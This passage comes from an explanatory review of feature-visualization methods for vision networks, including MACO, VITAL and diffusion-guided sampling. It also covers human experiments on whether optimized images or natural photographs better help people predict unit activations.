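*Feature Accentuation* (2024) applies the path test to images optimized from a photograph instead of noise, with a penalty for changes that move the activations in a chosen layer away from those of the photograph. Averaged over the network's layers, these images resembled photographs of their class even more closely than the photographs resembled each other, while conventional optimized images again scored low. Optimized images therefore do not always follow an unusual path. But the high score is partly a direct result of the penalty, which favors natural activations in one layer. A very strong penalty also improved the match in early layers but worsened it in later ones.

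An image could score high and still misrepresent what the unit responds to. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of a unit that responds to grass in a network whose training photographs always show cows on grass. A realistic optimized image of a cow in a field would pass the test, although the cow has nothing to do with the unit's response. Natural top examples pass automatically and could mislead in the same way.

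Geirhos and colleagues, much like Olah and colleagues, advise forming hypotheses from optimized images and testing them in other ways. Fel (2025) gives optimized images a similarly limited role in *Sparks of Explainability*. One method there extracts the concepts that a ResNet uses for each of its 1,000 classes and estimates how much each concept matters. The optimized images illustrate those concepts.

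## Generating inputs that stay close to natural images

Geirhos and colleagues found that optimized images take an unusual path through a network. One remedy is to keep the images closer to photographs, which researchers have tried to do with increasingly elaborate constraints. The images have become much easier to recognize, but a recognizable image can still produce an activation at the far end of a unit's distribution.

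### Fixing the frequencies

The early constraints included blurring or shifting the image during the ascent and penalizing differences between neighboring pixels. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) report in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* that these constraints fail on larger networks, including deep ResNets and vision transformers. Generator networks still produce realistic images for these larger networks, but they add content of their own, so Fel and colleagues wanted a constraint that didn't require a second network.

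Magnitude constrained optimization (MACO) uses the Fourier transform to describe an image as a sum of waves. Each wave has the form r·exp(iφ), where the magnitude r is its strength and the phase φ determines where its peaks fall. MACO sets every magnitude to its average over the photographs in ImageNet and uses gradient ascent to adjust only the phases. It fixes the magnitudes because images made for a vision transformer with the method of Olah and colleagues contained far more fine-grained pattern than photographs do. People also recognize objects mainly by phase, so the constraint should remove noise while still allowing recognizable content.

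However, an image with natural magnitudes can still look unnatural, and if its phases are random, it looks something like clouds. Every MACO image also has the same magnitudes, so the image for a unit that responds to fine mesh has no more fine detail than the image for one that responds to clear sky. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an image may have to depart from the natural spectrum to reveal some of what a network relies on. *Feature Accentuation*, which starts from a photograph and keeps its magnitudes fixed, found that MACO gave slightly noisier images with less contrast.

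To test MACO, Fel and colleagues made images for 500 class outputs in each of three networks. Other classifiers recognized the MACO images more often than images made with the older method. For a ResNet, six other classifiers put between 82% and 97% of the MACO images in the right class, compared with 20% to 64% of the older method's images.

They also ran an experiment with 174 people. Each trial showed two copies of a photograph, each with a different part covered, and participants guessed which copy would activate a class output more. Some participants had MACO images of the class to help them, some had images made with the older method, and a control group had neither. The odds of a correct answer were 2 to 2.5 times as high with MACO images as in the control group, depending on whether a mask hid the unimportant parts of the images. Images made with the older method gave no significant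 advantage over the control group.

MACO therefore helped where the older method did not, but all the units were class outputs. One of the two covers hid the area that mattered most for the class, and the other hid a different object or another part of the same one. A participant who recognized the class from the MACO images, such as "broccoli", could probably answer without knowing anything else about the unit. No group saw photographs that strongly activate the class output, so the experiment doesn't show whether MACO images are better than natural examples.

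Making the images more natural also lowered their scores. On one vision transformer, MACO images had an average class score of about 5. When the researchers stopped cropping the image and adding random noise during the ascent, the score rose to 11.7, but the images looked less like photographs of the class.

### Matching the activations of photographs

The method of Görgün and colleagues, VITAL, gives up maximizing the activation. It adjusts an image until the activations it produces in several of the network's layers resemble those produced by a set of real images, usually 50. For each channel, it sorts the activations of the generated image from smallest to largest and does the same for the real images, averaging the sorted lists. The loss compares the two lists position by position:

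loss = (1/n) Σ (zᵢ − rᵢ)²

where zᵢ is the i-th smallest activation for the generated image and rᵢ is the average i-th smallest for the real ones. Sorting discards location, so an eye may appear anywhere. But if real images activate an eye channel in only one or two places, an image covered in eyes has a high loss. This prevents the repetitive patterns that often spoil images made by maximizing an activation.

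The generated images depend on which real images are chosen as references. For a class output, Görgün and colleagues use random photographs from the class, and the standard version of the loss does not include the output. The image generated for "agaric" (a type of mushroom) therefore shows how the network represents photographs with that label, which may include features that the agaric output does not depend on. When the researchers weighted each activation by its estimated contribution to the output, the image kept the mushroom's cap and lost most of the rest. They describe this as a trade-off between an image that people understand easily and one that is faithful to the network's reasoning. The causal argument for optimization favors the weighted version.

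For a hidden unit, the references are the 50 image patches that activate it most, weighted in the same way. A VITAL image of a hidden unit is therefore a kind of summary of its top natural examples, and can omit anything missing from those examples.

VITAL's images are much easier to recognize than those from earlier methods. CLIP, which was not used to make them, correctly classified 66.6% of those made for ResNet-50, compared with 69.1% of real photographs, 12.9% of MACO images and 6.7% of images made with Olah and colleagues' method. ResNet-50 itself correctly classified only 29% of the MACO images, which is hard to reconcile with the high scores that Fel and colleagues report for a similar network. The studies used different image sizes and other settings, which evidently affect the results a lot.

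Görgün and colleagues also compared images made for 90 hidden units of ResNet-50 with the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. A randomly chosen generated image activated the unit more than a randomly chosen photograph from those 50 in 56% of cases for VITAL, 31% for the older method and 26% for MACO. VITAL, which doesn't maximize activation, roughly matched the strongest photographs, while the two methods designed to maximize it usually fell short of them.

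In a study with 58 people, VITAL scored best on all three tasks. Participants rated how well images fitted a class name, rated how well images generated for hidden units fitted the patches that activate those units most, and described images in their own words. The free descriptions are the most convincing result because participants had no hints about the answer. The ratings for hidden units are less convincing because VITAL builds its images to resemble those patches.

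A second study, with 42 people, used the task with covered photographs. For nine hidden units, participants were right 95% of the time with VITAL, 89% with MACO and 87% with the older method. But the study had no group that worked without generated images. Such a group was right 83% of the time in a pilot study by Fel and colleagues, who therefore changed where they placed the covers. Neither study of VITAL tested natural examples as a rival explanation.

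### Explanation as a choice of distribution

MACO and VITAL both aim for an image that represents the unit. The probability distribution q that Zhou and colleagues propose instead has to satisfy some demand on the unit's activation s(x) and otherwise stay as close as possible to the distribution of natural images, p. They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)]

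The sum runs over all images. It is zero if q and p are identical, and it grows as q puts more probability on images that are rare under p.

We could impose a hard cutoff, requiring every image to have an activation above m. The closest distribution to p is then p restricted to those images, with their probabilities scaled up to add to 1. Any other choice would needlessly change the relative frequencies of the remaining images. Collecting every image in a dataset with an activation above m amounts to sampling from this distribution.

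The demand that Zhou and colleagues prefer is that the average activation be at least m. The solution follows from a standard technique, Lagrange multipliers. If natural images already average m or more, q is simply p. Otherwise, one adds a term for each condition, with a multiplier β for the average activation and λ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1:

L = Σ q(x) log [q(x)/p(x)] − β [Σ q(x)s(x) − m] + λ [Σ q(x) − 1]

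At the minimum, a slight change in any single q(x) leaves L unchanged, so the derivative with respect to q(x) is zero:

log [q(x)/p(x)] + 1 − βs(x) + λ = 0

Solving for q(x) gives p(x) exp(βs(x)) times a constant, and the constant must make the probabilities sum to 1:

q(x) = p(x) exp(βs(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ p(x) exp(βs(x))

The KL divergence is convex in q, so this is the unique global minimum. The distribution is "tilted" toward high activations, because increasing the activation by 1 multiplies an image's weight by exp(β). Raising β raises the average activation, so a researcher can increase β until the average reaches m.

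Suppose 90% of natural images give a unit an activation of 0, 9% give 1, and 1% give 5. At β = 1, the three groups have weights of 0.90, 0.09 × e ≈ 0.245, and 0.01 × e⁵ ≈ 1.484. Dividing each weight by their sum, 2.629, gives the shares in the fourth row of the table.

| Distribution | Activation 0 | Activation 1 | Activation 5 | Average activation | KL divergence from natural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
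| Natural images | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0 |
| Cutoff just above 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.4 | 2.30 |
| Tilt, β ≈ 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 1.4 | 0.64 |
| Tilt, β = 1 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.56 | 2.9 | 1.95 |
| Cutoff just above 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 4.61 |

Moving the cutoff past 1 replaces 90% of the images at once, whereas the tilt changes gradually with β. At the same average activation of 1.4, the tilt is also much closer to the natural distribution. But it keeps many images that don't activate the unit at all and offsets them with two and a half times as many of the strongest, so the cutoff gives a better picture of what usually activates this unit.

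### Tests on a toy problem and on DINOv3

Zhou and colleagues first compared the two demands using points in a plane, drawn from four round clusters. A point's activation depended only on its direction from the center and ranged from 0 to 8. They set the cutoff and the tilt to give the same average activation, then measured each resulting distribution's total variation distance from the original, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for those with no overlap. They also measured how far each distribution moved when the target average rose by 0.08.

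| Target average | Distance from natural: cutoff | Distance from natural: tilt | Movement: cutoff | Movement: tilt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.203 | 0.150 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| 6 | 0.418 | 0.314 | 0.032 | 0.015 |
| 7 | 0.620 | 0.510 | 0.035 | 0.019 |

The tilt did better throughout, as expected, since it is defined by its closeness to p. But high activations are common in this problem because one of the four clusters lies almost entirely near the maximum. This makes it an easier case than an SAE feature that is nearly always zero.

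Nobody can write down p for real images, so Zhou and colleagues use a diffusion model trained on ImageNet as a stand-in. At each step of removing noise, the model predicts the finished image. Their sampler, EnergyDPS, computes the feature's activation on this prediction and shifts the unfinished image in the direction that would raise the activation. This only approximates the tilted distribution, because an exact correction would depend on quantities that are unknown at the intermediate steps. The sampler also stops making these shifts once the activation passes a preset cap, a rule that the formula for q does not include.

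They applied it to DINOv3, a recent vision model, using features from a variant of a sparse autoencoder at one middle layer. One rival method, DiffExplainer, also uses a diffusion model but adjusts a text prompt instead of the image, so it can only reach images that some prompt would produce. A related method, DEXTER, has to use actual words. For a feature that seemed to respond to wing-like shapes, it reached an activation of 1.4, while the others reached about 15. The paper calls the second rival MACO but describes it as adjusting pixels directly, which is not how Fel and colleagues' MACO works.

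For 100 features, the researchers tuned each method to reach about the same activation as the top four photographs. They then showed sets of four images to four people and two language models, without revealing which method had produced the images. The people and models described what the images in each set had in common and rated how clear it was from 1 to 4.

| Method | Activation | Image quality (QualiCLIP) | Clarity: four people | Clarity: GPT-5.4 | Clarity: Gemini |
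|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method labeled MACO | 16.5 | 0.42 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| DiffExplainer | 15.3 | 0.33 | 1.8 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| EnergyDPS | 16.2 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.1 |

The column for people averages the four individual scores, and these averages differ slightly from the paper's own summary. All four people rated EnergyDPS highest, though its lead over the next-best method ranged from 0.13 to 1.33 points. The raters' descriptions also agreed with each other slightly more for EnergyDPS. On a second measure of image quality, EnergyDPS scored about the same as DiffExplainer, and at a later layer its QualiCLIP score was no better than MACO's.

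These tests show that EnergyDPS makes clearer pictures at a given activation. They don't show whether the descriptions are correct, because nobody used the descriptions to predict the features' activations on new images. The raters also didn't see natural examples, so the study doesn't show whether generated images are better than the four photographs that set the target.

### Ordinary behavior or a softer extreme?

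In the example with activations of 0, 1 and 5, 90% of the images that activate the unit have an activation of 1. At β = 1 their share falls to 14%, so most of the activating images drawn are the rare ones with an activation of 5. Drawing images in proportion to their activation, in line with how Cammarata and colleagues measured the contributions to a curve detector, would make the share of the weaker images 64%.

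The mix of images in the tilted distribution depends heavily on β, as the invented unit that gives 10 for snow and 4 for dogs shows. At β = 0.5, about 25% of the distribution is dogs, 10% is snow and the rest is images that don't activate the unit. At β = 1, snow makes up 86% and dogs 11%. A researcher who looked only at the distribution for β = 1 might dismiss the dogs as stray examples, although they account for 95% of the unit's total activation in the data. The distribution matches the natural frequencies only at β = 0, where it equals p.

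The distributions that Zhou and colleagues sampled in practice were far from that. For one feature, images from the unguided diffusion model had an average activation of about 0.001, while guided samples averaged 6, 10 and 16 at three guidance strengths. Even the weakest guidance produced about 5,000 times the average activation of unguided images. A measure of the distance between sets of images was 0.3 for two unguided sets, compared with 30, 49 and 65 for the guided ones.

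Looking at images across several activation levels can still reveal more than looking only at those with the highest activation. In one case, images with lower activation showed green surfaces and white lines like those of a tennis court, often without a ball. As activation increased, a tennis ball came to dominate the image and the surroundings varied more. Zhou and colleagues conclude that extreme activations can overemphasize one aspect of what a feature responds to. This example covers only one feature and relies on generated images, but the change could not be detected from the strongest examples alone.

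The diffusion model also influences what appears in the images. When Zhou and colleagues replaced it with one trained only on faces, the quality score fell from 0.58 to 0.48. In another experiment, they steered the images toward a text prompt about a great white shark while keeping a feature's activation between about 16 and 18. The images changed drastically to match the prompt. Zhou and colleagues take this as a warning against adding outside goals, but it also applies to their own method. If such different images activate a feature about equally, the diffusion model's learned range of natural images must determine much of what the viewer sees.

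### Strength and frequency inside a diffusion model

In *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, the network under study is itself a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion 1.5. The researchers optimized images for SAE features in one of its layers. A feature can behave differently at each denoising step, so they counted how often each feature ranked among the 20 most active at each step. They then optimized a separate image for each of up to three steps where this count peaked.

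To keep the results recognizable, they started from an image the model had generated while they artificially boosted the same feature. Ascent from random noise produced only noise in every channel and feature they tried. They also penalized values outside the range that the model's decoder normally handles. The optimized images still produced activations well above ordinary levels. One feature reached 10.6 at one step and between 7 and 8 at the others, while its maximum in normal operation was 3 to 4.

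In that case the optimized images seem to have been informative. They showed strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, and the dataset examples shared this diagonal composition but no object or texture. Someone with only the dataset examples would probably have missed the diagonal. However, the researchers judged this by eye and did not test whether diagonal images activate the feature in general.

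The feature that responds to human figures had its strongest response at the peak where it was least often active. Its optimized images reached an activation of 6.7 there, and 3.4 and 1.8 at the other two peaks. The images at 6.7 and 3.4 clearly showed a person, but those at 1.8 stayed plain and looked much like their starting point.

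## Whether people predict a unit better from optimized or natural images

Researchers who tested MACO, VITAL and EnergyDPS on people compared generated images only with other generated images. Borowski and colleagues had already compared photographs with the optimized images of Olah and colleagues in 2020. They included the photographs as a simple baseline and were surprised to find that people predicted a unit's behavior better from the photographs than from the optimized images.

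### One trial

A participant sees a screen of images for one channel of InceptionV1. Nine reference images on the right activate the channel strongly, and nine on the left push its activation as low as possible. All 18 are optimized images in some blocks of trials and photographs in others. Two query images, always photographs, appear in the center. One activates the channel strongly, and the other is near the bottom of the channel's activation distribution.

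The participant picks which of two query images strongly activates the unit by clicking a number from 1 to 3 next to that image, where 3 means very confident. There is no time limit, and participants see the correct image after each answer. Guessing gives 50% accuracy.

On their project page, Borowski and colleagues put the task more simply, asking which image in the center is more similar to those on the right. An easy trial might show dogs on one side and people on the other, so the participant only has to notice which query contains a dog. Other channels seem to respond to something small, such as eyes, in images that otherwise have little in common.

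Borowski and colleagues wanted to know how much the images could help at best, so they made the task easy. The strongly activating query image was among the top 110 of the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set, and the other was among the bottom 20. Participants usually saw reference images from both ends of the distribution, and they got feedback throughout. But the researchers chose most of the channels at random, across the whole depth of the network, so that the result would not depend on a few easily predicted units.

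The ten participants in Experiment I were all familiar with convolutional networks. They judged 45 channels with optimized references, with natural references and with no references. Experiment II had 23 participants, 13 of them lay people, and covered 80 channels. Participants saw either one or nine references from each end of the activation range, or sometimes only the strongly activating ones.

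### The photographs win

The table also includes an online repeat of Experiment I from 2021. Zimmermann and colleagues hired 260 crowdworkers for the repeat and showed each of them only one kind of reference.

| Experiment | References | Accuracy with natural images | Accuracy with optimized images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment I | Nine from each end | 92% | 82% |
| Experiment II | Nine from each end | 91% | 72% |
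| Experiment II | One, from the top | 73% | 64% |
| Online repeat | Nine from each end | 84% | 65% |

The margins of error (two standard errors) are 2 to 5 percentage points. (For a single optimized image, the abstract gives 65% instead of 64%.) Participants in Experiment I did little better than chance without reference images, so optimized images clearly give people some information about a channel, though photographs give them more.

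Because guessing alone gives 50%, the raw percentages understate the difference. Suppose that participants know the answer on a share k of the trials and guess on the rest. Their accuracy is then k + (1 − k)/2, which means that

k = 2 × accuracy − 1

In Experiment I, this gives 84% for natural images and 64% for optimized ones. In Experiment II, with the same number of references, it gives 82% and 44%.

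Photographs may help more partly because nine of them show more variety than nine optimized images, which often look alike. Going from one reference to the full set of 18 raised accuracy by 18 points with photographs and by only 8 with optimized images. But variety doesn't explain the whole gap, because people also predicted better from a single photograph than from a single optimized image.

When participants answered correctly, they also chose the highest confidence rating much more often with photographs than with optimized images, and they took about 3.7 seconds less on average. A few said the optimized images were exhausting to interpret. Participants' ratings of how well optimized images explained a channel's top photographs varied widely and averaged near neutral.

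Lay people did about as well as people who knew convolutional networks, with no significant difference between them, and both groups did better with photographs than with optimized images. How the researchers picked the channels also made little difference. They chose nine of the 45 channels in Experiment I because the optimized images for them looked especially interpretable, and most of the nine came from a selection that Olah and colleagues had published. Accuracy on these nine was slightly higher, but the difference was not significant for optimized images or photographs alone, and only just significant when Borowski and colleagues combined the two. This somewhat weakens Kriegeskorte's worry about hand-picked visualizations, at least as far as this task can measure it.

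Participants did better with photographs at most depths of the network, though not for every channel. For one channel, four of the ten participants answered correctly with optimized references and nine with photographs. For another, the numbers were reversed. Borowski and colleagues thought these two channels were hard in the worse condition because the references were so diverse. Ten answers per channel is very little data, but a researcher who looks at only one kind of image will probably misread some units that the other kind would have made clear.

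They also say they were often surprised that participants had found the right answer at all. A correct choice is therefore weak evidence that someone could describe the unit. Some participants said they worked by elimination, identifying the query that resembled the weakly activating references and choosing the other one. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, later confirmed that people can score above chance on this kind of task by elimination alone. The advantage of photographs over optimized images has nevertheless held up, and Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, found it in every network for which they made optimized images.

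### Do photographs have an unfair advantage?

The comparison may favor natural images over optimized ones because the queries are also photographs. The natural references and the correct query come from the same small group of top images, so they may share a subject, color scheme or background that has no effect on the unit but helps people match them.

Borowski and colleagues reply that researchers mainly want to explain how units behave on natural inputs, so natural inputs are the right ones to test. They add that defenders of optimized images usually count it as a strength that the images need not look natural, because this supposedly lets them show more precisely what a unit is sensitive to. If they did, people should have been able to use that precision to predict responses to photographs.

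The reply about natural inputs seems right as practical advice, since looking at other photographs is a sensible way to guess which photographs will activate a channel strongly. But this task can't establish as much as the reply about precision requires, as the unit that responds only to dog eyes shows. Someone who wrongly concludes from its top photographs that it responds to whole faces will still correctly pick a new dog over a car. The correlation between eyes and faces, which optimization is supposed to remove, does no harm here and probably helps, since a dog is easier to spot than a pair of eyes.

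In almost every case, the optimized reference images also activated a channel about ten times as strongly as the top photographs did, so they were far more extreme than anything participants had to judge. Borowski and colleagues tried to remove this difference by stopping the optimization once the activation matched that of the photographs. The resulting images had much less contrast, showed hardly anything meaningful and looked no more natural, so an ordinary level of activation evidently doesn't make an optimized image resemble ordinary inputs. The researchers did not use these images in the experiment.

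### Covering part of a photograph

Comments on this study from reviewers and readers, Chris Olah among them, prompted a second one that tested the causal argument directly. Zimmermann and colleagues reasoned that someone who knows what causes a unit's activation should be able to predict what happens when part of the image disappears. They made each pair of queries from a single photograph:

1. Take one of the 20 photographs that activate the channel most, out of about 600,000 from ImageNet's training set.
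2. Cover part of it with a square of 90 by 90 pixels, about 16% of the image, filled with the average color of the pixels underneath.
3. Find the position of the square that leaves the channel's activation lowest and the position that leaves it highest, and keep these two copies.

The participant sees, on the left, nine reference images for the channel and, on the right, the uncovered photograph with the two copies below it. The participant chooses the copy that activates the channel more, which means judging which copy's square hides less of what activates it. Both copies show the same scene, so the participant cannot choose between them by their general resemblance to the references.

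The study tested 18 of the channels from Experiment I, two from each of the network's nine main modules. It recruited 323 crowdworkers, and the results come from the 250 who passed five checks, for instance on whether they had answered some obvious trials correctly. Each worker saw only one of five kinds of reference:

- nine optimized images;
- the photographs that activate the channel most;
- a mixture of five photographs and four optimized images;
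- photographs in which everything is blurred except the patch that matters most to the channel;
- no references at all.

Olah and colleagues had recommended using optimized images and dataset examples together, so the condition that mixed them was closest to good practice. The blurred photographs helped most directly, by showing which part of each reference was important. Two of the researchers also answered every trial, to give an idea of how well a motivated expert could do.

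| References | Accuracy of crowdworkers | Accuracy of two researchers | Crowdworkers' time per trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimized | 67% | 69% | 7.1 s |
| Natural | 67% | 73% | 6.1 s |
| Mixed | 67% | 68% | 7.8 s |
| Natural, partly blurred | 66% | 70% | 9.0 s |
| None | 60% | 62% | 3.9 s |

These figures are from the body of the paper. The abstract of the published version gives 68% for optimized images, which doesn't affect the conclusion. Only the group without references differed significantly from the others.

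The causal argument implies that people should have done better with optimized images here, but Zimmermann and colleagues found no sign that they did. With these sample sizes, the data are compatible with an advantage of about 5 points for either kind of image, but not with a gap as large as the one in the two-choice task. The researchers themselves scored slightly higher with photographs, but there were only two of them, and they saw the same queries again in every condition.

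Careless work probably doesn't explain the tie. Crowdworkers took noticeably longer when they had references to study, and the two researchers, who had designed the task, scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowdworkers.

### Rules that ignore the unit

People who saw no references were still right 60% of the time, so the covered photographs themselves give something away. To find out how much, Zimmermann and colleagues scored four simple rules that use no information about the unit:

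| Choose the copy whose square... | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| is farther from the center of the image | 49% |
| hides less of what people tend to look at, according to a model of human gaze | 61% |
| covers the more uniform area, such as blue sky | 63% |
| hides less of the main object | 63% |

The best of these rules score within 4 points of people who had studied nine references. For the rule about the main object, three of the researchers judged each photograph, and the 63% is the average of their individual scores. The researchers estimate that a majority vote would have raised it to about 70%, above every group of crowdworkers. That comparison slightly favors the rule, because voting removes some individual errors and the crowdworkers each answered alone. Still, someone who knows nothing about a channel can do about as well as someone with pictures of what activates it by assuming that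 it responds to whatever stands out.

Crowdworkers seem to have relied on this assumption. Zimmermann and colleagues measured how often two sets of answers matched using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. With natural references, kappa averaged 0.33 between two people and 0.40 between a person and the gaze model. With optimized references, it averaged only 0.14 and 0.27. Agreement with the model was higher partly because the model applies a fixed rule, so its answers don't vary as people's do. The researchers suggest that people used photographs more consistently because photographs are more familiar to them. This consistency did not make the crowdworkers more accurate.

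Accuracy varied much more between channels than between kinds of reference. It was close to chance or moderately above it for most channels, clearly below chance for one early channel, and high for a few channels in other layers, including one that seems to respond to yellow and black. People also tended to do better when the two squares had very different effects on the activation. In some pairs the effects were similar, even though the procedure had picked the best and worst positions available, so there was little to predict.

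### Why the two tasks disagree

The two-choice task measures whether people can recognize another image of the kind that activates a channel most. Any feature the top photographs share helps with this, whether or not it affects the channel. Natural reference images show all these features in a familiar form. Optimized images leave out many of them, and participants have to work out what the strange shapes would look like in a photograph.

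In the occlusion task, the correct and incorrect answers have the same background, subject and colors, apart from what the squares hide. People have to know which part of the image matters, and ordinary photographs do not mark that part, so it makes sense that photographs lose their lead. We still need to explain why optimized images did not take the lead.

The optimized images may not contain the causal information, or not in a form that people can use. Or they may contain it, but the task was too coarse to show the benefit. The results for the partly blurred photographs favor the second explanation, because those photographs showed people which patch mattered most and accuracy was still only 66%. If such a direct hint makes no difference, a more precise picture of the cause may not help either.

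The placement of the squares adds to this suspicion. For the unit that responds to dog eyes, the procedure would put one square over the eyes and the other where it hardly lowers the unit's activation, quite possibly on the grass. Participants would choose the copy with the covered grass whether they thought the unit responded to eyes or to whole faces, because a square over the eyes also hides much of the face. Their answers would differ only if the second square covered another part of the face, such as the muzzle. Yet optimized images are supposed to help people make this very distinction between eyes and faces.

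When Fel and colleagues used the task to test MACO, they no longer placed the second square where it left the activation highest. This made it harder to succeed by assuming that the unit responds to the most prominent thing in the picture. Even so, images made with Olah and colleagues' method did not help significantly.

Coarseness doesn't fully explain the result, though. Every kind of reference raised accuracy by 6 or 7 points over having none, and people did very well on a few channels, so they could learn something from the references. For most channels, they learned about as much from optimized images as from photographs. The experiment does not refute the claim that optimization isolates causes, but it counts against the more practical claim that optimized images help people understand those causes better than photographs do.

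Zimmermann and colleagues note that squares of one fixed size and shape can only roughly cover the decisive part of an image, and they suggest trying finer changes, more channels and other networks. Borowski and colleagues warn that they tested only one method of making optimized images, and that predicting a channel's activation is only one possible use of an explanation.

Neither experiment asked people about ordinary inputs. The photographs that Zimmermann and colleagues covered were rare, about one in 30,000. Borowski and colleagues chose both query images from the far ends of the activation distribution. They say their scores may not carry over to less extreme queries, and they planned to test pairs of images with more similar activations.

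## Whether the results hold for ordinary inputs, newer models and a better test

Borowski and colleagues had planned to ask people about less extreme photographs. Zimmermann and colleagues did so in 2023, as part of a much larger repetition of the two-choice task. They mainly wanted to know whether progress in computer vision had also made individual units easier to understand, so they tested nine networks, from InceptionV1 to models that were recent at the time.

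### Nine networks

InceptionV1 was the smallest of the nine networks, with 6.8 million adjustable weights, and ConvNeXt-B, a newer convolutional network, was the largest, with 89 million. Two of the nine were vision transformers. Some of the networks differed mainly in their training. For instance, three were versions of ResNet-50: an ordinary one trained on ImageNet, one pre-trained on 400 million captioned images in the same way as CLIP, and one trained to resist adversarial examples.

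For each network, the researchers repeatedly picked a layer at random and then a unit from that layer. Picking units directly would have favored late layers, which usually contain more of them. This gave 767 units, and crowdworkers gave more than 130,000 responses about them. The main dataset consists of the 76,000 responses that passed every quality check.

Olah and colleagues had tuned their method for InceptionV1. Zimmermann and colleagues found that its fixed settings did not work well for other networks, so they adjusted two settings for each unit. They ran gradient ascent for at least 2,500 steps, stopping once the gradient was no longer shrinking. They also raised the weight on variety as far as they could while the images still activated the unit at least as strongly as any photograph did. If optimized images did worse than photographs under these conditions, poor tuning would be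 an unlikely reason. The researchers made no optimized images for the two transformers because they knew of no method they could justify.

With photographs as references, people chose correctly about 80% of the time in all nine networks. In each of the seven networks also tested with optimized images, they did worse with those. Geirhos and colleagues found that optimized and natural images produce more similar activations in a network trained to resist adversarial examples. With optimized images, people predicted the units of a ResNet-50 trained this way significantly better than those of the ordinary ResNet-50, but photographs still helped them far more.

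With photographs, people were also right more often when they felt sure of an answer than when they doubted it, and this held for almost every network. With optimized images, it held for two networks at most, so people usually could not tell when their answers were wrong.

None of the eight other networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, and most of the differences between networks were not statistically significant.

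### Less extreme photographs

In the standard version of the task, every strongly activating photograph comes from the very top of the distribution. Zimmermann and colleagues ranked the roughly 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet's training set by activation, took reference images from the top 180 and used the next 20 as queries. For ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, they then repeated the experiment with queries from further down:

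| Difficulty | Position of the strongly activating query | Photographs that activate the unit more |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | Ranks 181 to 200 | Fewer than 200 |
| Medium | 99th percentile | About 12,800 |
| Hard | 95th percentile | About 64,000 |
| Very hard | 85th percentile | About 192,000 |

The weakly activating query also became less extreme, apparently by the same amount, while the reference images stayed at the extremes. The experiment therefore directly tests whether someone who has studied a unit's extremes can predict its response to less extreme inputs.

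Accuracy with photographs dropped sharply at the 99th percentile and kept falling as the queries became less extreme. The researchers plot these accuracies without giving the numbers, but they call the first drop drastic and conclude that people's understanding of a unit's overall behavior is "relatively limited". With optimized images, they tried only one harder level, in the ordinary ResNet-50, and accuracy fell nearly to chance. Their text gives this level as the 99th percentile, but the chart legend in the published version labels it "Hard", which would make it the 95th.

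The drop affected almost every unit, but not equally. How well people had predicted a unit in the easy version said little about how much their accuracy would fall. A researcher therefore can't use a high score on extreme images to pick out the units whose top images are a reliable guide to the rest. (By mistake, only 63 of the 80 units in this experiment were the same at every level. Leaving out the others did not change the pattern.)

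Even the hardest pairs were unusually far apart. If the weaker query was at the 15th percentile and the stronger one at the 85th, they were 70 percentile points apart. Two photographs drawn at random are at least that far apart only 9% of the time ((1 − 0.7)² = 0.09), so most pairs of ordinary photographs would presumably be harder still.

The step to the 99th percentile is small in percentile terms, as the researchers say, but it moves the query from about 190th place to about 12,800th. An ImageNet class has only about 1,280 training photographs. As with the percentiles that Oikarinen and Weng sampled, a perfect detector of one dog breed would have ranked every photograph of that breed far above this point, so someone who had correctly identified the breed from the top images would still have to guess. For units like this, low accuracy confirms that the top images do not explain weaker activations,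 but it is not evidence that the label is wrong for strong ones.

### Does one peak mean one behavior?

Zimmermann and colleagues considered a related objection, that the harder task would be unfair if a unit's activation distribution had a large main peak and a small separate one at the far end, each produced by a different kind of image. References from the small peak could not then help anyone with queries from the large one.

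They plotted the distributions of 15 randomly chosen units, and each had a single peak that tapered off smoothly. From this they concluded that the harder queries belong to the same part of the distribution as the easy ones, and that a unit should behave similarly on both.

This is less reassuring than it sounds. The 15 units came from InceptionV1, whereas the harder task used two versions of ResNet-50. A histogram can also have one peak when the unit responds to two things. If the invented unit's activations for dogs spread widely around 4 and those for snow spread widely around 10, the two groups could merge into one long tail. A second peak can also be too small to see. Snow appears in only one image in a thousand, so it would hardly show on a plot of the whole dataset. Cammarata and colleagues could not see the strong responses of their curve detector on such a plot either. The check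 makes a large second peak unlikely in units of this kind, but the references came from the top 180 of 1.28 million photographs, and a peak made up of so few images would be invisible.

The objection helps answer the question of whether extremes describe ordinary behavior. If a unit responds to different things in different parts of its range, its top images are a poor guide to the rest of that range, and the low accuracy correctly reflects this.

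It is still unclear why people failed at the 99th percentile. A unit may respond there to something recognizable that the top images do not show, or its activations may be close to noise. Zimmermann and colleagues took the references from the extremes, so their data fit both explanations. An experiment could separate the two by taking the references from the 99th percentile instead. If accuracy recovered, the photographs at that level would have something in common that people can see.

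### An automatic version of the task

The 2023 experiments cost about $12,000 and covered a tiny fraction of the units in nine networks. In *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024) replaced the participants with a program that uses DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people.

Call the strongly and weakly activating queries q₊ and q₋, and the two sets of nine reference photographs E₊ and E₋. Let s(q, E) be the average similarity between a query and the photographs in a set. The program calculates

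evidence = [s(q₊, E₊) − s(q₊, E₋)] − [s(q₋, E₊) − s(q₋, E₋)]

and turns the result into a probability of answering correctly:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−γ × evidence))

The constant γ sets how confident the program is. The researchers fitted only this constant, using the human scores for 5% of the units. A unit's machine interpretability score is the average of p over 20 trials.

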